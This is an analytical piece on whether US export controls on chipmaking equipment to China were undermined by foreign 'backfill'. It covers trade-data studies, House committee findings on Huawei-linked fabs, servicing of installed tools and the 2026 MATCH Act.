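The best test of backfill so far is *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. It uses monthly trade data from January 2017 to August 2024 for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, Malaysia, South Korea and Taiwan. It covers only the rules that applied to China as a whole, not Entity List additions. Two sets of these rules, in October 2022 and November 2023, affected chipmaking equipment.

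Exports to China might have risen for reasons unrelated to the controls, such as a boom in chip production. To account for this, the economists use a version of difference-in-differences. They compare the change in exports to China of the types of equipment the rules affected with the change in exports of the same equipment to other countries, which removes worldwide trends. They also compare it with the change in exports to China of chip-related products outside the rules, which removes general swings in Chinese demand.

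The study finds no significant change in US equipment exports. The central estimate is a rise of about 19 percent, with a margin of error from a fall of about 5 percent to a rise of about 49 percent, so a collapse in exports would have been detectable.

For the other six exporters together, the coefficient is 0.508. The model works in logarithms, so this means a rise of e^0.508 − 1, or 66.2 percent, worth about $11.45 billion a year over the average before the controls. The economists found no similar surge before the rules took effect, and the increase grew stronger after about eight months. It varied a great deal by exporter:

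| Exporter | Change in equipment exports to China |
|---|---|
| European Union | +139% |
| Singapore | +94% |
| Japan | +65% |
| South Korea, Malaysia | No significant change |
| Taiwan | −38% |

The 66.2 percent figure may be too high, because China was investing heavily in new fabs at the time and may have particularly wanted the kinds of machine that the rules covered. When Bonnet and colleagues control more strictly for Chinese demand, the coefficient drops to 0.313, equivalent to a rise of about 37 percent, which is still large and statistically significant.

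### How both sides can be partly right

These results seem to contradict the toolmakers, since US exports did not fall. But a company can lose market share without losing any revenue.

If $11.45 billion is a 66.2 percent increase, the other exporters must have started from about $17.3 billion a year and reached about $28.7 billion. Suppose that the United States exported $10 billion a year throughout, a round number chosen for the illustration:

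| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Other exporters | $17.3 billion | $28.7 billion |
| United States (assumed) | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Total | $27.3 billion | $38.7 billion |
| US share | 37% | 26% |

The American share falls by eleven percentage points even though no American exporter loses sales. With the stricter estimate, it falls to 30 percent. With a starting figure of $6 billion, which is closer to actual 2023 exports, it falls from 26 percent to 17 percent. Bonnet and colleagues' own charts also show the United States losing share of China's equipment imports in 2023 and 2024, while the EU and other suppliers gained.

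So the toolmakers could truthfully say that they were losing market share, even though their critics were right that the accounts showed no damage. If the United States had kept its 37 percent share of the larger market, it would have exported about $14.2 billion, or $4.2 billion more than in the example. That $4.2 billion is the most the toolmakers could claim to have lost on these numbers, and the true loss was probably much smaller.

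One reason is that the largest increase came from the EU, where ASML is the dominant toolmaker. Bonnet and colleagues mention its growing Chinese orders for deep ultraviolet scanners. Trade data do not distinguish one type of machine from another, but a Chinese fab that bought an extra scanner was not choosing ASML over an American supplier, and may even have needed more American etchers to go with it. Japan is a better guide to whether foreign rivals replaced American sales because Tokyo Electron competes directly with Lam and Applied Materials, though Japan exports scanners too.

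The other reason is that customs data record where a machine is shipped from, regardless of who owns the factory. Applied Materials and KLA have large plants in Singapore, and Lam's biggest is in Malaysia. A machine shipped from one of these plants to China counts as a third-country export, so some of Singapore's 94 percent rise probably came from American companies.

In his report, Allen estimated the three companies' revenue from selling chipmaking tools in China and divided it by the value of all US exports of such tools to China. The ratio was 1.1 in 2016, so nearly everything the companies sold there was shipped from the United States. It rose to 1.6 by 2021 and 3.1 by 2024. If US exports were flat between 2021 and 2024, the companies' sales in China almost doubled.

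The companies had moved production abroad partly to stay outside the controls. Wallace told investors in 2020 that a new rule would affect KLA's Californian factory but seemingly not its plants in Israel and Singapore. People in the industry told CSIS that Chinese customers have more recently demanded that suppliers ship from outside the United States and keep American citizens out of the supply chain. In these cases the controls hurt American factory workers more than the companies, a harm that the toolmakers did not stress in Washington.

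### Sales borrowed from later years

Both sides rely on sales figures from a period when Chinese fabs were stockpiling machines because they expected tighter rules. In July 2024 the heads of ASML and ASM, a Dutch maker of deposition tools, said Chinese customers would probably buy less soon because they were struggling to "digest" what they had. A Lam executive described similar behaviour the following month. Allen concludes that many of the machines had probably not yet been installed.

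Reinsch and colleagues report that China provided 45 percent of the major Western toolmakers' revenue in early 2024, nearly double its share a year before. If much of that was early buying, the record results of 2023 and 2024 included sales that would otherwise have come later. That makes them weaker evidence that the controls did no harm, and a poor guide to how the companies will do once the early buying ends.

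But it weakens the toolmakers' case just as much. Bonnet and colleagues think Chinese firms were also rushing to buy European and Japanese machines before those governments tightened their own rules. The increase was 74 percent after the November 2023 rules, compared with 28 percent after the October 2022 rules, and they attribute the difference partly to fear of further restrictions. A fab that buys three years' worth of Japanese etchers at once may not have switched suppliers permanently. The surge also enlarged the whole market, so the $4.2 billion in the example includes some demand that would not have existed without the controls.

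The rush seemed to be fading by the end of 2024, when China's share of Lam's revenue was well below its level a year earlier. That fits the stockpiling explanation, but the share would also fall if Chinese toolmakers were winning orders or if Lam was selling more to fabs elsewhere. The backfill argument depends on Lam's share of the Chinese market, which China's share of Lam's revenue doesn't measure. Reinsch and colleagues suggested that the Commerce Department survey toolmakers to find out how many Chinese tenders go to American, Chinese and third-country suppliers.

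## Did continued tool sales weaken the controls on AI chips?

The backfill dispute is about who earns the money from Chinese fabs, but China hawks in Congress care more about what those fabs make. In October 2022, Washington limited sales of the best AI processors to China. They argue that those limits only work if China can't make a good enough substitute. Its main substitute is Huawei's Ascend range of AI chips, and SMIC makes advanced chips for Huawei largely with American, Dutch and Japanese machines. By their reasoning, each machine sold to a fab that works for Huawei slightly weakens the limits on finished chips, and it hardly matters whether Lam or Tokyo Electron sold it.

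In November 2024, a month before BIS issued its new rule, Representatives Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi wrote to Applied Materials, Lam, KLA, Tokyo Electron and ASML asking for details of their sales to China. They acknowledged that some toolmakers opposed further US-only controls on grounds of competitiveness, but argued that tighter controls and a thriving toolmaking industry "simply are not mutually exclusive", as Alper and Shepardson reported in *US lawmakers press top chip equipment makers for details on China sales*. The companies' revenue at the time supports their argument, though stockpiling had inflated it. All five companies cooperated, and the House Select Committee on the CCP published its findings in October 2025.

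### American machines and Huawei's 2023 phone chip

In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, well beyond the 16/14-nanometre limit that the US rules were meant to enforce. Bloomberg later reported that SMIC had used machines from Applied Materials and Lam, but its sources said SMIC had bought them before the October 2022 ban. If so, the chip is evidence against the older, looser rules and provides little evidence about the effect of later sales.

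Douglas Fuller, a political scientist who studies China's chip industry, blames loose licensing after the ban. The committee's licence data give this some support. When BIS put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, it presumed denial only for tools "uniquely required" for chips at 10 nanometres and below, and promised to judge everything else case by case. From January 2021 to December 2024, one toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC or its affiliates. BIS approved 110, refused 22, and returned or was still considering the rest. Over a similar period, it approved 39 of a second toolmaker's 66 applications and refused five.

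The committee did not know which items BIS had approved, but thought they were very likely not advanced tools. Its figures also don't separate licences granted before October 2022 from later ones, so they don't show whether Fuller or Bloomberg's sources are right. Both could be right, since a fab that bought its etchers in 2021 would still need parts for them in 2023.

### How Huawei's fabs stayed off the list

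Huawei designs chips and officially leaves manufacturing to others, but according to the House committee, it directs a network of nominally independent fabs and toolmakers and has invested in more than 60 Chinese chip companies since 2019. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimated that fabs linked to Huawei bought $7.3 billion of foreign tools in 2024.

Listing fabs one by one was likely to miss these purchases. A new company with an empty building is not on the Entity List, and it doesn't yet make the advanced chips that would trigger the end-use control. By the time BIS has enough evidence to list the company, it already has the machines.

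An investment company owned by the Shenzhen city government owns Pengxinwei (PXW), a major Huawei fab that BIS listed in December 2022. The same investor owns SwaySure and Shenzhen Pensun Technology, which BIS did not list until two years later. Both were among the top 30 Chinese customers of all five toolmakers between 2022 and 2024. A 2025 BIS rule was meant to extend listings to the subsidiaries of listed companies, but doing this for PXW would not have covered SwaySure or Pensun, because they are its sister companies.

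The committee's revenue figures show how much the delay mattered. The committee calls a company "restricted" if it is on the Entity List, the Treasury's list of companies closed to American investors, or the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

| Share of 2024 worldwide revenue | Two of the three US toolmakers | ASML and Tokyo Electron |
|---|---|---|
| From companies already restricted at the time of sale | 2% | 9% |
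| From all companies restricted by February 2025 | 20% | 19% |

The first row supports the toolmakers' complaint about unequal rules. Between 2022 and 2024, the three US companies' combined sales to already restricted customers fell by 56 percent, while their foreign rivals' more than tripled. The second row supports the hawks, because it shows that American companies were as exposed to a customer as anyone else until Washington restricted it.

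The committee is particularly critical of Lam. From 2023 to 2024, Lam's sales to companies already restricted fell by about $900 million, while its sales to the wider group, which includes companies the US restricted later, rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. The committee suspects that Lam shifted its sales to companies standing in for the customers it had lost. A less suspicious explanation is that these were new fabs buying a full set of machines, and would have been among the best customers of any company selling etchers. The committee doesn't allege that any of the five toolmakers broke the law. Applied Materials has separately faced a Commerce Department fine over sales to China, according to Manufacturing Dive.

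### How much of the $38 billion went into legacy chips?

The committee's total of $38 billion for the five companies' sales to China in 2024 covers every kind of tool and servicing. The industry replies that much of the demand is for legacy chips, which have little to do with AI.

The industry is probably right that most of the money China spent on tools did not go toward advanced chips. The committee itself found that China's capacity to make advanced logic chips had grown only slightly since 2020, while its share of the market for older chips was rising. If China was buying tens of billions of dollars of tools a year and adding few advanced production lines, most of the tools must have gone elsewhere.

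In 2024 the five toolmakers sold about $5 billion to companies already restricted, or 13 percent of the $38 billion. The three US toolmakers accounted for $786 million of that, Tokyo Electron for $1.23 billion and ASML for $2.98 billion. The share is much larger if it includes customers that Washington restricted later. For four of the five toolmakers, companies restricted by February 2025 supplied 45 percent of all Chinese revenue from 2022 to 2024. These shares are only a rough guide to how much equipment went to advanced chipmaking, because SMIC is also China's largest producer of older chips.

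But the industry's distinction between legacy and advanced sales is weaker than it sounds, because many machines can do both jobs. ASML's NXT:1980i, an older immersion scanner, is useful for making 28-nanometre chips and can also make 7-nanometre ones, though less efficiently. In 2023 and 2024, export controls barred its sale only to certain advanced Chinese fabs. After the Dutch government stopped exports of the newer models in late 2023, Chinese orders for the 1980i nearly tripled within a year, purportedly for fabs making older chips. Some of those machines may be making chips for products such as washing machines, but they could make AI chips later or be moved to another fab.

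The committee therefore wants country-wide controls on every tool that can handle 300-millimetre wafers, the size that all advanced fabs use. That would close the gap, but it would also end a lot of trade unrelated to AI.

### Chinese AI chip output

Estimates of China's AI chip production in 2025, collected by the House committee, suggest that tool sales had not defeated the chip controls. The US government thought Huawei would make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips, and press reports put the figure at the equivalent of 250,000 of its best model, the 910C. One outside analysis estimated as many as 800,000 because of a stockpile of HBM, but expected a fall to about 300,000 in 2026 if memory stayed scarce. The highest of these estimates is less than 6 percent of the more than 14 million AI chips that US companies expected to install at home in 2025, many of them two to four times as powerful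 as the 910C.

The gap was still wide in late 2026. In November the research group Epoch AI published *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, which estimated that the site, one of China's largest for AI, had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A single site is only a rough guide to the whole country's capacity. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

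Huawei's chips are still useful. In December 2026 TechNode reported that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was already running substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950. So China has a substitute in limited quantities, partly thanks to foreign tools. The tool sales weakened the controls but did not come close to cancelling them. That could change as fabs start using the machines they bought in 2023 and 2024.

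Memory matters more here than the phone chip because a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) seems to be the main limit on Huawei's output. CXMT, which BIS left off the Entity List in December 2024, plans to produce HBM in volume. It was a top customer of four of the five toolmakers, and a sister company was a customer of all five. If CXMT succeeds, the tools it bought will have helped Chinese AI more than most of the other tools in the $38 billion of sales.

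### Do bans speed up China's own toolmaking?

The toolmakers also warn that a ban gives Chinese fabs a reason to buy from Naura or AMEC, and that those companies will eventually compete with American ones worldwide. CSIS's Gregory Allen answers that China's policy of self-reliance came first. The committee makes the same case, citing a 2015 Chinese roadmap that called for domestic immersion scanners by 2025 and EUV scanners by 2030. The committee puts the state's main chip investment fund at about $100 billion over three rounds, starting in 2014, and suspects that Chinese toolmakers may already have as much capital as they can use.

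This deals with Beijing's intentions, but it doesn't show that bans have no effect. Besides money, a new toolmaker needs fabs that will run an unproven machine and report its faults, and a fab that can freely buy Lam's etcher has little reason to volunteer. The committee agrees that customers and their feedback are essential, but argues that narrow controls help Chinese toolmakers by letting them replace foreign machines one at a time, whereas a complete ban would force them to replace everything at once while their customers were shrinking. Nobody has tested this, and a complete ban would need Dutch and Japanese cooperation that Washington doesn't have.

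The effect also depends on the machine. *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis in the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, judges Chinese etching and deposition tools to be at or near the standard required for advanced chips, though China would struggle to build enough of them quickly. Chinese lithography tools are much further behind. The objection is therefore strongest for the machines that Lam and Applied Materials sell, and weaker for ASML's. But even in lithography, Chiu (2026) writes in Lawfare's *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* that China's leading chipmakers may receive a domestic immersion scanner by the end of 2026, though it is not yet ready for production.

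### Servicing the machines already in China

A ban on new sales does not affect the machines that Chinese fabs already own, which need constant attention from the toolmakers' engineers. American companies withdrew their engineers from the advanced fabs when the US-persons rule took effect, but Dutch and Japanese law allowed ASML and Tokyo Electron to keep theirs there.

Bloomberg reported that in early 2025 officials from the new Trump administration met their Japanese and Dutch counterparts to discuss stopping this work. The talks seem to have achieved little, since ChinaTalk described both companies in 2026 as still able to service tools in fabs known to make advanced chips. The House committee also found that ASML had applied for US licences to send items to SwaySure, Qingdao Si'En and its own repair subsidiaries in China. BIS had approved none of the applications the committee reviewed,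 but ASML could still send most items from the Netherlands without a US licence.

Some experts think a cut-off would make all the affected tools unusable within a year. ChinaTalk doubts this, though it concedes that nobody really knows what would happen. Most of the field engineers are Chinese, hired locally or through subcontractors, and would still be in China after their employers left, probably on better pay. Parts would be harder to replace than the engineers. An immersion scanner regularly needs a new excimer laser, which comes from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or from Gigaphoton of Japan. A Beijing company might be able to supply one instead, and there is a busy trade in unauthorised parts.

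Chiu argues that Washington should use servicing as leverage. China relies on just 343 deep ultraviolet scanners for advanced chipmaking, so servicing them matters a lot. Chiu also argues that American and allied servicing is speeding up China's development of its own scanners, and that existing US rules allow a response.

The committee had suggested one such route. US law restricts dealings with goods that someone has exported illegally or is about to use illegally. BIS could announce that advanced Chinese fabs have probably obtained some of their machines or parts through illegal exports, and then require a licence from anyone, of any nationality, who services those fabs. The US would not have to wait for new Dutch or Japanese laws, but it would infuriate both governments. A cut-off would also surprise China only once, because Chinese fabs would then have a strong reason to learn to do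 the servicing themselves.

### The MATCH Act

By 2026, pressure for tighter controls came mainly from Congress. BIS had made no substantial change to the rules on chipmaking tools since December 2024, and the administration had loosened some limits on AI chips during trade talks with Beijing. But in April 2026 the administration ordered a halt to some tool shipments to Hua Hong, another large Chinese chipmaker. Such an order could put US toolmakers at the same disadvantage to foreign competitors that they had complained about in 2024.

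The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act is meant to remove the imbalance by putting ASML and Tokyo Electron under the tougher limits that already apply to American companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Lawmakers Propose Crackdown on Chip Tool Sales to China* (2026). In its summary of the bill, Senator Ricketts's office (2026) objects to "allied companies backfilling U.S. tools". The toolmakers make the same argument, but here it supports further restrictions on sales. The text before the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) likewise calls for "a level global playing field".

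The first version of the bill, introduced on 2 April, went well beyond matching existing rules. According to the think tank CNAS (2026), it would have cut off SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC from tools and servicing, and restricted cryogenic etchers as well as immersion scanners. The limit on etchers would have reduced Lam's sales too.

Freifeld reported in *Micron pushes US Congress to crack down on chip tool sales* that Micron, the largest US memory maker, was one of the main forces behind the bill. Micron told legislators that China could come to dominate memory chips as it has solar power. Micron competes directly with CXMT and YMTC, so both sides of this debate have commercial interests.

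After protests from the industry in the United States and abroad, the sponsors narrowed the bill. According to Freifeld, the revised text:

- dropped the country-wide limit on cryogenic etchers but kept a new one on immersion scanners
- barred foreign companies from selling to those SMIC, CXMT and YMTC facilities where Washington already forbids American tools
- required licences to service equipment in the covered facilities, without a policy of refusing them.

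The MATCH Act would give the allies 150 days to adopt matching controls, after which the United States would impose its own through the foreign direct product rule (FDPR). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, claimed that "without these tools, China can't make their own chips" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act*, 2026). That is too strong for legacy chips, but Mast was presumably thinking of advanced ones.

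The narrower bill gives the three US toolmakers much of what they asked for in 2024, but it isn't clear that they want it. Freifeld names Lam, Applied Materials and KLA among the companies lobbying on the bill but doesn't say which side they took. They have reasons to hesitate, since the bill would write the present controls into law and no later administration could relax them without Congress. It also relies on the FDPR, which they had opposed using against allies, and a Chinese fab that can't buy scanners has less use for American etchers. But the bill would also help them, because Tokyo Electron could no longer sell to fabs that are closed to Lam.

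ASML has more to lose, since the bill puts up to $9 billion of its sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). China's share of its revenue was already expected to fall from 33 percent in 2025 to about 20 percent in 2026, The Next Web reports. ASML calls the bill a bad idea that would speed up China's own toolmaking. In late November, negotiators were still working on the text, and Congress planned to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on DigiTimes of Taiwan.

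The Dutch government objects to the MATCH Act on grounds of sovereignty as well as cost. It lobbied against the bill in June, and Prime Minister Rob Jetten has called the bill "extremely unwise". In early December the Dutch parliament wrote to Congress, arguing that the bill would undermine the technological lead it was supposed to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

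Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, and several ministers raised the bill with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, who joined by video. According to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" and that Europe's own controls had no leakage. The claim about leakage depends on whose rules one applies. ASML's $2.98 billion of sales to restricted Chinese companies in 2024 may have been legal in the Netherlands, but they are the kind of sales the bill's sponsors want to stop.
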